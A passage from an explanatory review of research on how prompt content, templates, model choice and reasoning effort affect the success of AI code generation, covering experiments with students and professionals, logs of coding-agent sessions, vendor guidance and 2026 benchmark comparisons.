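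A bigger concern is that Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules" that participants never saw, so a program could fail for assuming a different but sensible working day. The long template's headings also closely match the kinds of hidden test, which may have given participants hints about what to consider. Sharma's NestJS prompts overlapped similarly with the scoring, but people filling in this template had to work out the rules themselves. The long template would probably help less on tasks not designed around missing rules.

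Onagh and Nayebi also found that programs scored higher when the specification included functional requirements, invariants or forbidden behaviour, and lower when it included acceptance criteria. But in the templates as printed, only the long one has the first three, and only the short one has acceptance criteria. The analysis therefore mostly repeats the comparison between the two groups, and can't show which headings made the difference.

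### How sure people were of their code

People without a template expected their programs to pass about 57% of the hidden tests, but the programs passed 35%. Participants overestimated because their programs had passed every test they had written themselves, and any case they hadn't thought of was missing from both the prompt and those tests.

The long template had the opposite effect. Its users expected a pass rate of about 43% and achieved 66%, underrating their code by about 22 points. Perhaps listing the edge cases reminded them how many ways a program can fail. Users of the short template made the most accurate estimates, overrating their code by about 6 points. These figures are rough because participants gave their estimates on a five-point scale.

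Onagh and Nayebi say the long template improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On average, though, its users' confidence was as far from their accuracy as that of people without a template. Underconfident users spend time checking code that is better than they think, but overconfident users accept broken code, which is usually the worse mistake for someone who plans to use the first answer.

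Asking the model how confident it is may not help much. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that models, too, are systematically overconfident about their own code, and more so when the code belongs to an existing repository.

### A conversation, not a single attempt

The experiment measured the result of a short conversation, not one-shot success. Participants could send ChatGPT as many prompts as they liked before submitting, and they sent 4.9 on average, about one of them for debugging. People with the long template sent fewer debugging prompts, possibly because their first answers were better, but the researchers didn't test those answers separately.

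The planning itself may also have helped. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they measured the effect of "explicit specification work", including planning and reflection, not just the text. In their prompts, people with the long template mentioned only about 60% of what they had written down, according to an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels about three quarters of the time. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people being better able to judge ChatGPT's answers, even against rules they had left out of their prompts.

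The short template partly controls for the effect of planning, since its users also stopped to think and write before they prompted, but gained little. A stricter experiment would add one group that had time to think but no template to fill in, and another that received a finished specification written by someone else.

After the first submission, the researchers added a requirement to each task, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays, and let everyone revise their programs. The paper's confidence figures imply that the revised programs passed about 40% of the hidden tests in the group without a template, 73% in the short-template group and 74% in the long-template group. The short-template group's improvement is surprisingly large, since its programs had passed only 40% in the first round. Perhaps revising gave its members a chance to reconsider the rest of the program. If so,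 the long template's advantage over the short one was mainly in the first version.

### Beginners writing prompts for Codex

Onagh and Nayebi's participants had at least studied how to write requirements. In 2023, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues ran an experiment using Codex with 120 students from three American institutions who had taken only one programming course (*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, 2024).

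A website showed each student the name of a function and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. It gave no description in words because, in an earlier study by other researchers, about a third of students' prompts were copies of the expert's description. The student typed a description, Codex wrote the function from it, and the site ran the tests and displayed the result. The student could then revise the description or move on.

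Only 24% of attempts worked. Students eventually solved an average of 4.7 of their 8 problems, and one student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt. Codex could solve all of these problems, since the researchers had checked that each had a working description.

*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in this experiment. Of the 637 first prompts, 187 (29%) produced a working program. Such direct measures of one-shot success with prompts that people wrote themselves are rare in this literature.

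Many students blamed their vocabulary. In interviews, 46 of the 120 guessed that the model worked by looking for keywords, so some tried to sound more like programmers.

### Missing information or the wrong words

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the StudentEval prompts in *Substance Beats Style* to test whether students fail because they don't know the technical terms or because they leave out information.

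To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers replaced technical terms in the prompts with other words that students had used for the same idea, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". They tried 65 replacements and generated 200 programs per prompt with each of two Llama 3.1 models. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one brought no reliable improvement. Some replacements in the other direction made the results worse, such as "set" instead of "list" or "print" instead of "return". These are errors of content as well as wording, because a set is a different kind of data from a list, and printing an answer doesn't return it.

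To test the effect of missing information, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt needed for each problem, usually three to six. One function had to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student's first prompt said to multiply quantities by prices, add up the results and apply the tax, but the program failed. The student then added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

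A student's last prompt for a problem succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. In some of the successes with a missing clue, the function's name supplied the missing fact, and in others the student had written the expected answers into the prompt.

Students whose edits led back to an earlier wrong result eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for other students. In three quarters of these cycles, the student only reworded the prompt or adjusted the detail of a clue already in it, and 90% of the cycles involved a missing clue.

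The gap between 86% and 40% probably exaggerates the effect of a missing clue. The researchers drew up the lists partly from what successful prompts contained, and a student who omits a fact may also have misunderstood the problem. The vocabulary test is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the words.

### Whether newer models change the result

The 29% figure is out of date because Codex dates from 2021, but later models still had trouble with the prompts. Babe and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on first prompts that had failed with Codex, and it produced a correct program 11% of the time. Lucchetti and colleagues found the collection still difficult for the Llama 3.1 models of 2024. None of these researchers tested the prompts on a leading model of 2025 or 2026.

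A current model would probably round a grocery bill to whole cents without being told, so the success rate would almost certainly be higher today. Missing information probably still matters, though. RealSWE tested seven 2026 models working as agents, and all of them solved fewer repository tasks when the request contained less information.

*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on beginners, although its model, GPT-4o mini, is no longer current either. In 2024, more than 900 engineering students in an introductory course worked on six problems, this time in a chat where they could correct the model. Nearly three quarters of the students failed on their first prompt for at least one of the three easy problems, and about 90% did for at least one of the harder ones. Almost everyone who failed at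 first on an easy problem eventually solved it, but only 44% of those who failed at first on the hardest problem did.

The researchers examined 1,286 of the failed first prompts. On every problem, more than 60% of these prompts didn't state the function's return type (the kind of value it gives back). On the three easy problems, 64% to 89% didn't properly describe the result itself.

These counts don't show which omissions caused the failures, because the researchers didn't examine successful prompts for comparison. They also counted missing argument names as mistakes, although the tests didn't require argument names. One student's program for adding up even numbers failed only because the function wasn't called `foo`, the same problem as with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench.

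Writing ability may still matter in other ways. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students build small web applications through prompts alone, without seeing any code. The students' results correlated with their scores on a computer science test (0.39) and their grades on an essay (0.29), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science remained statistically significant, but the link with writing did not (p = 0.066).

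A grader who didn't know the results also rated the students' prompts for coherence, clarity and suitable complexity, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with application quality. Clear, well-organised prompts are often more complete, and the ratings don't separate clarity from completeness, so the correlation doesn't contradict the findings of Lucchetti and colleagues.

### Professional programmers

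*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers at the consulting firm Accenture, which also employs the researchers. The developers averaged 9.6 years of experience and used AI coding tools at work. They wrote prompts for three short tasks, practised for an hour with a tutoring program, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks. GPT-4.1 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 on eight qualities.

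| Quality of the prompt | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Output requirements | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Specificity | 68.6 | 72.1 |
| Adaptability | 66.9 | 69.6 |
| Testability | 59.3 | 69.2 |
| Context | 56.6 | 69.9 |
| Error handling | 52.6 | 68.7 |
| Constraints | 50.5 | 66.5 |

The developers wrote clearly from the start but said much less about constraints and error handling. The tutoring program responds to a prompt with questions, such as what the function should do if a list is empty. Scores rose most for constraints, error handling and context, while the clarity score stayed the same.

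The researchers never generated and tested programs from these prompts, so it is unknown whether the code got better. The tutoring program used the same model and scoring instructions as the final evaluation, which means the developers had practised on the test's own scoring. Without a control group, the study can't rule out that some of the gain came from writing more prompts. The starting scores may have been low partly because the researchers had removed details from the tasks. One task was to calculate the difference between two dates in years, which gives a programmer few constraints to include in a prompt.

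Mehra and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between years of experience and prompt scores, and concluded that writing prompts is a separate skill. But with 15 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a substantial relationship in either direction is still possible.

### Agreement with the benchmark experiments

Changes in wording made no significant difference in Fagadau and colleagues' Copilot experiment, and replacing students' terms with standard ones did not reliably help either. People who rephrase a failed request are therefore probably changing the part of the prompt that matters least.

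The two studies also had similar results on procedure. Onagh and Nayebi's short template, which asked people to plan, helped about as little as the instruction to plan tests in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. In both studies, asking specifically about awkward cases caught or prevented many more mistakes, even though the question supplied no answers.

Missing information seems to lower success more in the experiments with people. When Akli and colleagues deleted one requirement from each HumanEval prompt, pass@1 fell by 11.8 points, while the gap between students' complete and incomplete prompts was 46 points. Part of the difference is that a HumanEval prompt usually still contains examples after the deletion, whereas Codex received only a student's description and the function's name and inputs. A student's prompt could also lack several clues at once.

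Zi and colleagues showed how far scores can rise when a prompt contains all the information a model needs. People writing their own prompts are unlikely to see gains that large. Onagh and Nayebi's participants had training in requirements and a template with questions about edge cases, but the programs they submitted still failed a third of the hidden tests. Benchmark gains from detailed prompts are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user can expect from advice to "be more specific".

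## Records of everyday use and the advice of model makers

Records of everyday work show the tasks people really had and the prompts they wrote for them, which makes them more realistic than experiments, where researchers choose the tasks and decide who gets which prompt. But in these records, a detailed prompt and a good result may go together for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### Prompts linked to pull requests

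Open-source developers sometimes post a link to a ChatGPT conversation in the pull request it helped with. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) studied 265 of these pull requests. In 80 cases ChatGPT gave advice but no code. In 53 it wrote code that the developer didn't use, and in 89 the developer used at least part of its code. The other 43 were closed without being merged.

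The study scores each prompt from 0 to 2 on three qualities:

- Context: the prompt shows where the change belongs and includes evidence, such as existing code or an error message.
- Specificity: it states the goal, the scope and the constraints.
- Verification: it gives a way to check the answer, such as a test or an expected output.

The average scores were 1.48 for context, 1.08 for specificity and 0.58 for verification, so developers often pasted in code but rarely stated how they would judge the answer.

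The table shows how much each extra point multiplied the odds of success in the first two stages and the rate of merging in the last stage. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Stage | Pull requests | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes code | 218 | 2.1* | 66* | 0.9 |
| The developer uses the code | 141 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5* |
| The project merges the pull request | 261 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

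The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a vague prompt had a 9% probability of getting code, or odds of 1 to 10, an odds ratio of 66 would raise the odds to 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 8.9 to 487, which would put the raised probability anywhere between 47% and 98%.

Even the low end is a large effect, but much of it probably reflects what the developers were asking for. In one prompt with a specificity score of 0, a developer asked how programmers usually name a certain kind of function, and ChatGPT answered in words. The study counts this as a prompt that produced no code, although the developer hadn't asked for any. Another developer asked for a pattern that matches a certain ID format. That prompt scored only 1, and ChatGPT wrote the pattern.

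The scoring may also have inflated the ratio, because humans scored specificity for the prompts that led to code, while ChatGPT scored it for the prompts that didn't. On 80 prompts that both scored, ChatGPT's scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

Specific prompts lost their advantage once ChatGPT had written code. Developers were no more likely to use the code if the prompt was more specific, and specificity had no significant effect on merging. The interval for merging, 0.81 to 1.41, is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

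Verification was the best predictor of whether the developer used the code. Among the 89 developers who used some of it, each extra point for context was associated with about 12.5 percentage points more of ChatGPT's code in the final change. Neither verification nor context had a significant effect on whether the change was merged, which also depends on the project's policies, the rest of the change, and whether someone else has already done the work.

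### The task and the developer behind the prompt

Tasks that are easier to specify may also be easier for a model. One developer in the study asked for Kotlin code that draws white text with a black outline on an image. The prompt got full marks for specificity and verification, and the developer used the code. The result is easy to check by eye, and many programs already do something similar. Another developer asked whether a different way of recording log messages would work in a system that does many things at once. This prompt scored 2 for context and specificity but 0 for verification, and the developer didn't use the answer, which no rewording of the prompt would have made easy to check.

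The developers differ too. Someone who knows a project well can write a precise request, notice a mistake in the reply and adapt the code to fit, but might also have succeeded with a vaguer prompt.

Sserunjogi and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causes. They adjusted for pull request size and checked that their main results held up when they accounted for the project and prompt length, but they had no measure of task difficulty. An experiment such as Onagh and Nayebi's avoids this problem by assigning templates at random, so skilled people and easy tasks are about equally common in each group.

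The study also can't give a one-shot success rate, because the scored text includes later messages in the conversation and some developers may have shared only the conversation that finally worked. The conversations come from earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### How often users correct an agent

Recorded sessions with coding agents include developers' corrections as well as their requests. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected such sessions from developers who installed Entire, a tool that logs their work with agents and links it to the code they save. The first release, in April 2026, contained more than 6,000 sessions, and Kim and colleagues took the first requests for RealSWE from a snapshot of about that size. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with 229,000 prompts.

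In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Counting the times when a user interrupted the agent midway raises the figure to 50.2%.

The published share of prompts that are corrections is consistent with both high and low success rates for first results, because the researchers counted prompts, not sessions. Suppose nine users each send one request and get what they want, while a tenth sends one request and nine corrections. Nine of the 19 prompts, or 47%, are corrections, although 90% of the first results were right. If instead ten users each send one request and one correction, half of the prompts are corrections, but none of the first results were right.

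The rate has other weaknesses as a measure of failure:

- Some pushback isn't a response to a mistake. The instructions for labelling the prompts count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction.
- A small language model did the labelling. In a check on 100 prompts, it agreed with the human verdict on whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time.
- Many prompts don't ask for code. Only 12.1% asked for new code, while 18.2% asked for an explanation of existing code or behaviour.

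The collection also lacks sessions in which the user gave up and threw away the agent's work. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned in this way and scored zero. The users are early adopters who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

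Corrections are a routine part of this work. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, so it usually acted on an unclear request without checking what the user meant. Pushback was especially common, at 74%, in work on the visible parts of websites and apps, perhaps because people find it hard to describe a design they like before they have seen one. The overall rate of pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 even though stronger models came out, possibly because users gave them harder tasks.

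Larger collections have a similar bias. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory. Those sessions also come from developers who put their logs in public repositories.

### Prompt patterns in shared ChatGPT conversations

*Unlocking Code Simplicity*, by Della Porta, Recupito and colleagues, compares prompting techniques using 329 conversations that contain 2,405 pieces of Python code. The conversations come from DevGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT links that developers had posted online. The researchers used a language model to sort the prompts into zero-shot, few-shot, chain-of-thought and persona prompts, and combinations of these. They then measured the code's length and the number of decisions it contains, and calculated three measures based on the symbols it uses.

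Of the five measures, only code length differed significantly between the prompt patterns (p = 0.003), and the pattern explained less than 1% of the variation in length. Zero-shot prompts with chain-of-thought led to a median of 7 lines of code, compared with 11 for few-shot prompts. The p-values for the other four measures were all above 0.35.

Della Porta and colleagues recommend chain-of-thought prompts for shorter and more maintainable code, but their data hardly support this. Developers who paste in examples may have bigger tasks, which could explain their longer code. The statistical test treats all 2,405 pieces of code as independent, although many come from the same conversation, so even the difference in length is less certain than its p-value indicates. A seven-line program is also no better than an eleven-line one if it leaves out the handling of edge cases.

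Porta and colleagues also studied shared conversations. According to a summary by Sserunjogi and colleagues, common prompt patterns did not uniformly improve maintainability, security or reliability. These comparisons agree with the experiments on technique, but they are weaker evidence because each developer chose both the task and the prompt.

### What OpenAI advises

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, its documentation advised developers to keep prompts for them simple and direct and to avoid asking for step-by-step reasoning. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, its GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task.

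OpenAI's newer guides distinguish more clearly between the result a developer wants and how the model should reach it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing what a good result looks like, which constraints matter and what the answer should contain, then letting the model find an efficient way to produce it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests that developers describe the conventions of their codebase, any behaviour that other parts of the program rely on, and which decisions need the user's input.

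The same guide offers long sample prompts. The one for coding style has about 180 words and starts by telling the model to be thorough and write high-quality, correct code. The guide presents its samples as responses to behaviour OpenAI has seen in the models, but gives no test results comparing the models with and without them.

### Claude Code's shorter system prompt

Anthropic's advice has changed quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* that a well-crafted prompt can make the difference between generic output and exactly what the user needs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and found "no measurable loss" in its own coding tests.

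Some of the deleted rules had conflicted with users' requests. The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default, which was wrong for users who wanted them. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed examples of how to use the agent's tools, because it found that they limited what the newest models tried. Those examples showed how to do a task, so the finding doesn't mean users should leave out examples of the result they want.

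Anthropic also kept part of the old text by moving the instructions on checking and reviewing code into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them.

The company hasn't published the scores behind "no measurable loss", the number of tasks, or the size of loss that its tests could have detected. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that the team uses both external and internal evaluations, and that "We don't have complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the output (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Older models still get the full system prompt.

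Wu also said that the team's main tests give Claude a complete definition of the task and the full codebase. The result therefore suggests that the newest models need fewer general rules when the request is complete. It doesn't show how well they work when a user leaves out the rule about the extra cent.

### "Less about prompt engineering"

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its team, went further in an interview with the investment firm Y Combinator. Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* quotes him as saying that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" and more about giving Claude a hard task and a way to check its own work. He also called over-specifying a very common mistake among experienced engineers, who try to make the model do a task exactly as they would.

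Cherny, for example, described asking Claude in only a few sentences to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in another programming language, Swift. He told Claude to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done.

The request was short, but the old app served as a detailed specification. It showed what every screen should look like, and the comparison gave Claude execution feedback on each attempt. Few users who want something new have a finished copy to point to. Cherny also advises better prompting and supplying missing context when the model struggles.

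Other Anthropic documents clarify the role of a prompt's content. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a request leaves something open, Claude has to decide based on its best guess of what the user wants. Anthropic's prompting guide for the same model cites early testers who, on complex and well-specified problems, got systems in a single pass that had previously taken days of revision.

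Model makers have a commercial interest in making prompting seem easy, since more people will pay for a tool that needs no special skill. Claiming that a new model makes the old tricks unnecessary also helps to sell it. But the makers can run far more tests than outside researchers, and customers would notice if the advice made their results much worse. The advice to drop procedural instructions also agrees with independent work such as Kadam's, in which most techniques did no better than several plain requests. The makers' own evidence is mostly unpublished evaluations, testers' reports and anecdotes, so outsiders can't tell from it how much a longer prompt would still add.

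## Choice of model compared with choice of prompt

A programmer whose first request fails can rewrite the prompt or send the same prompt to another model. To find out which change usually helps more, researchers have to run several models with several prompts on the same tasks. Leaderboards give every model the same prompt, and most prompt experiments use only a few similar models, so a gap between models on a leaderboard can't be compared directly with a gain from a prompt experiment. For example, AgentCoder added 5.9 points to GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, where the plain prompt had left only 9.6 points to gain. Comparing that gain with a 20-point gap between two models on hard repository tasks doesn't show whether it was large or small.

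### Seven models with full and short requests

RealSWE varies both the model and the prompt. Kim and colleagues gave seven models the same 381 repository tasks, once as full issue reports and once as the short requests that developers usually type.

| Model | Full report | Short request | Loss in points | Cost per task, short request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 | 3.2 cents |
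| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 | 16.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 | 1.3 cents |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 | 6.5 cents |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 | 2.3 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 | 33.2 cents |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 | 18.1 cents |

On full reports, the average gap between any two of the seven models is 7.3 points, close to the average loss from a short request (6.4 points). The best and worst models are 19.8 points apart, about three times the loss from a short request, but that range depends heavily on which models the researchers include, and here mostly on MiniMax M3. The five strongest models lie within 5.5 points of one another, and those five lost an average of 7.1 points when the request was short.

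MiMo V2.5 solved 48.4% of tasks with a full report, more than the 45.9% that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model, solved with a short request. However, MiniMax M3 solved fewer tasks with a full report than any other model solved without one.

Someone choosing among the five strongest models would gain more from a fuller request than from the best model when reporting a bug, but slightly more from the best model when asking for a feature. On bug fixes, the five models' scores are within 4.9 points of one another, and a short request lowered them by 9.7 points on average. On new features, the scores are within 6.1 points of one another, and a short request lowered them by 4.5 points on average.

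All of these gains come from the prompt's content. Style alone made no significant difference in this experiment, so the choice of model matters far more than the prompt's style.

Price was a poor predictor of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about ten times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro but solved fewer tasks with either kind of prompt.

### Changes in the ranking

MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place on full reports to second on short requests, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A buyer who relied on the full-report scores might have picked Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task as MiMo V2.5 Pro.

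The change is small, because second and fourth place were only one point apart and repeated runs of the same model varied by about as much. Kim and colleagues do, however, report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. They counted a task as solved if at least two of three runs solved it, whereas the plain averages in the table give a shift of only 1.5 points. The researchers also chose this pair from 21 possible pairs, so the result is weaker than its interval suggests.

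Short requests also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 19.8 points to 15.8. This is mostly because each model lost a similar share of its successes, between 10% and 16%, and stronger models had more successes to lose. But the spread among the four models just below DeepSeek V4 Pro widened from 1.7 points to 3.3.

### Other experiments with several models and prompts

In 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-4o on HumanEval with a plain prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt closed less than a third of that gap, while AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% to 96.3%, above o1-mini's plain-prompt score. When both models used AgentCoder, GPT-4o led by only about two problems. So an older kind of model with a good procedure can match a newer one with a plain prompt. But AgentCoder is closer to a small piece of software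 than to a better prompt, because it runs the code and calls the model repeatedly.

Khojah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 32 prompts per function. Their best and worst models were 5.3 points apart on average, while the best and worst of the 32 prompts for GPT-4o were 10.4 points apart. The true effect of the prompt is probably smaller, because the best of 32 prompts scores well partly by luck.

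Dhuri's rules for server code changed the results much more than the choice of model did. The five models' programs had between 12 and 44 defects without the rules and between 2 and 9 with them, so the worst model with the rules did better than the best model without them. These results measure how well the programs followed the stated rules, not whether they worked. Still, a company that mostly cares that its code follows its own rules has good reason to write them down before paying for a stronger model.

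### Whether stronger models gain less

Wang and colleagues also had the two models write short descriptions of existing code, which a language model from the GPT family rated from 1 to 5. They compared a plain request with five techniques, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer or to play an expert. All five techniques raised the rating for both Java and Python on GPT-4o and lowered it for both on o1-mini. For Python, self-criticism changed the rating most on both models, raising it from 3.71 to 4.46 on GPT-4o and lowering it from 4.12 to 3.71 on o1-mini.

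This is the clearest evidence that a technique can improve one model's output and worsen a stronger model's. However, the evidence comes from prose about code, and the rating model may have scored GPT-4o's output higher simply because of the style the techniques produced.

By contrast, in Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiment on Java tasks without examples, the longest system prompt widened the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models from 4.8 points to 13.1. It lowered the smallest model's score by 6.1 points and raised the largest model's by 2.2. A very small model may not be able to follow several extra rules while solving the problem.

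Using a stronger model gives little protection against missing content in the prompt. In Akli and colleagues' HumanEval experiment, the strongest models lost nearly as much as the average model when a requirement was missing. In RealSWE, the stronger models lost more points than the weaker ones and a similar share of their successes.

Both patterns make sense if the kind of prompt matters. A strong model can work out a procedure on its own, but it can only guess at a fact that the user left out. The larger models that Zi and colleagues tested managed with shorter descriptions, so strong models probably guess well in some cases. It is still unclear how well the strongest models guess, because RealSWE did not test the leading models of its time.

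### The gap between leading models in late 2026

On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a coding model whose weights anyone can download, and published its scores alongside those of competitors. The table shows some of these results. The internal tasks come from Amazon's own businesses.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
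| DeepSWE | 71.3% | 75.2% | 71.2% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% |
| Amazon's internal tasks | 85.3% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 65.4% | 55.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 62.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 29.3% | 31.5% | 9.3% |

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are between 4.0 and 7.6 points apart on each of these benchmarks, and none of them leads on all four. These gaps are about the size of the prompt effect in RealSWE, although the tasks differ. The gaps to cheaper and older models are much larger. On Amazon's internal tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, compared with 40.8% for the older Opus 4.8. No prompt change in the RealSWE experiment had an effect close to that size.

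Which of two models looks better can depend on the benchmark. Ergo is 2.9 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and 19.9 points behind it on Amazon's internal tasks. Amazon considers its internal tasks the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. Amazon also has little reason to invent a test on which a competitor clearly beats its new product.

Models' scores differ more on harder tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models that score between 81.5% and 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, the same seven range from 7.6% to 57.9%. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, scores 92.8% on the older version, compared with 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only 27.3% on the newer one, compared with 55.8%.

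Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of informal, incomplete requests. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, and they grade a solution partly on things the request doesn't mention, such as whether the agent also fixed the same bug in neighbouring code. At the October launch, the top three of eight models were Opus 5.5 (45.5%), GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Grok 4.7 (28.6%), and Kimi K3 was last with 17.7%. The same eight models had all scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version.

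Cognition's benchmark, which uses incomplete requests, spreads models' scores out, while RealSWE's short requests brought them closer together. These results don't necessarily conflict, because RealSWE shortened the requests but kept the same tasks, whereas Cognition also changed the tasks. The reference solutions in Cognition's new version edit 89% more lines of code on average. Terminal-Bench 4.0 spreads scores out just as much, even though Cognition cites a Terminal-Bench task as an example of a complete specification. Task difficulty could therefore account for the whole difference between the two results.

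A small test on companies' private code gives a similar spread. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' benchmark despite the name, covers eight models, each run in an agent program such as Claude Code or Codex. Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.2%. Each model made 80 attempts, eight on each of ten tasks, so the five-point gap between the top two models is only four attempts. The 17.6-point gap between the two OpenAI models, which both ran in Codex, is more likely to reflect a real improvement, but ten tasks are too few to show how large it would be elsewhere.

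General rankings are a poor substitute for coding scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's overall index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional fields but called it bad at software engineering.

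The leading models may differ less on ordinary work than on any of these benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that recent models complete most day-to-day tasks, and that its engineers now complain more about style, design and speed than about code that doesn't work. If a task is easy for every leading model, neither a better model nor a better prompt can raise its success rate much.

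### Reasoning effort

Users of reasoning models can also change the effort setting, which affects the result even when the model and prompt stay the same. At higher effort, the model writes more reasoning before and between its actions, so the user waits longer and pays for more tokens.

Leaderboards often don't show how much the effort setting contributes. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition ran each model five times at every available effort level and reported the level with the highest average. This shows a model's best performance, but a user who keeps the default setting may get worse results. It also slightly favours models with many effort levels, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance.

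According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, this model at its highest effort ranked first of 74 on the testing firm's general index, of which coding makes up a quarter. But it averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, the highest cost of any model in the comparison.

Raising a model's effort level can also leave the user with nothing. For the December 2026 demonstration *Make No Mistakes*, the developer behind jock.pl sent short prompts for six small programs to several Claude and GPT models at different effort levels. One prompt was "Make a modern to-do app. Single HTML file. Make no mistakes." The developer used no system prompt or agent and sent each model one request per task at each effort level.

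At maximum effort, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku produced no code on any of the six tasks because they spent all 128,000 output tokens allowed on each attempt on reasoning. The developer then reran the Claude models that had run out of tokens this way, using the same prompt and effort but adding a feature that shows the model how many tokens it has left. The website shows these second tries separately, so they don't replace the failures.

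Reasoning can't be turned off in Opus 5.5. With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 5.5 still used up its allowance on hidden reasoning in two of the six tasks.

The developer warns that single runs can't rank the models, which is right for comparing one to-do app with another. But 18 failures in 18 requests are unlikely to be due to chance. They occurred in a setup where a single response has to hold both the reasoning and the finished program. Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index at the same maximum-effort setting, so that setting doesn't prevent success in general. An agent that works through many shorter responses may be less likely to run out of room.

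The words "make no mistakes" probably made little difference, since they don't describe anything the app should do, but nobody ran the same requests without them to check.

### Choosing a model, a prompt or a setting

The ranking of the few strongest models changes from one benchmark to the next, and the gaps between them are about as large as the gain from a fuller request. A user who already has one of these models will probably gain more by stating the desired behaviour than by switching to another. This takes one or two sentences, and it helped with every model that Kim and colleagues tested on this point.

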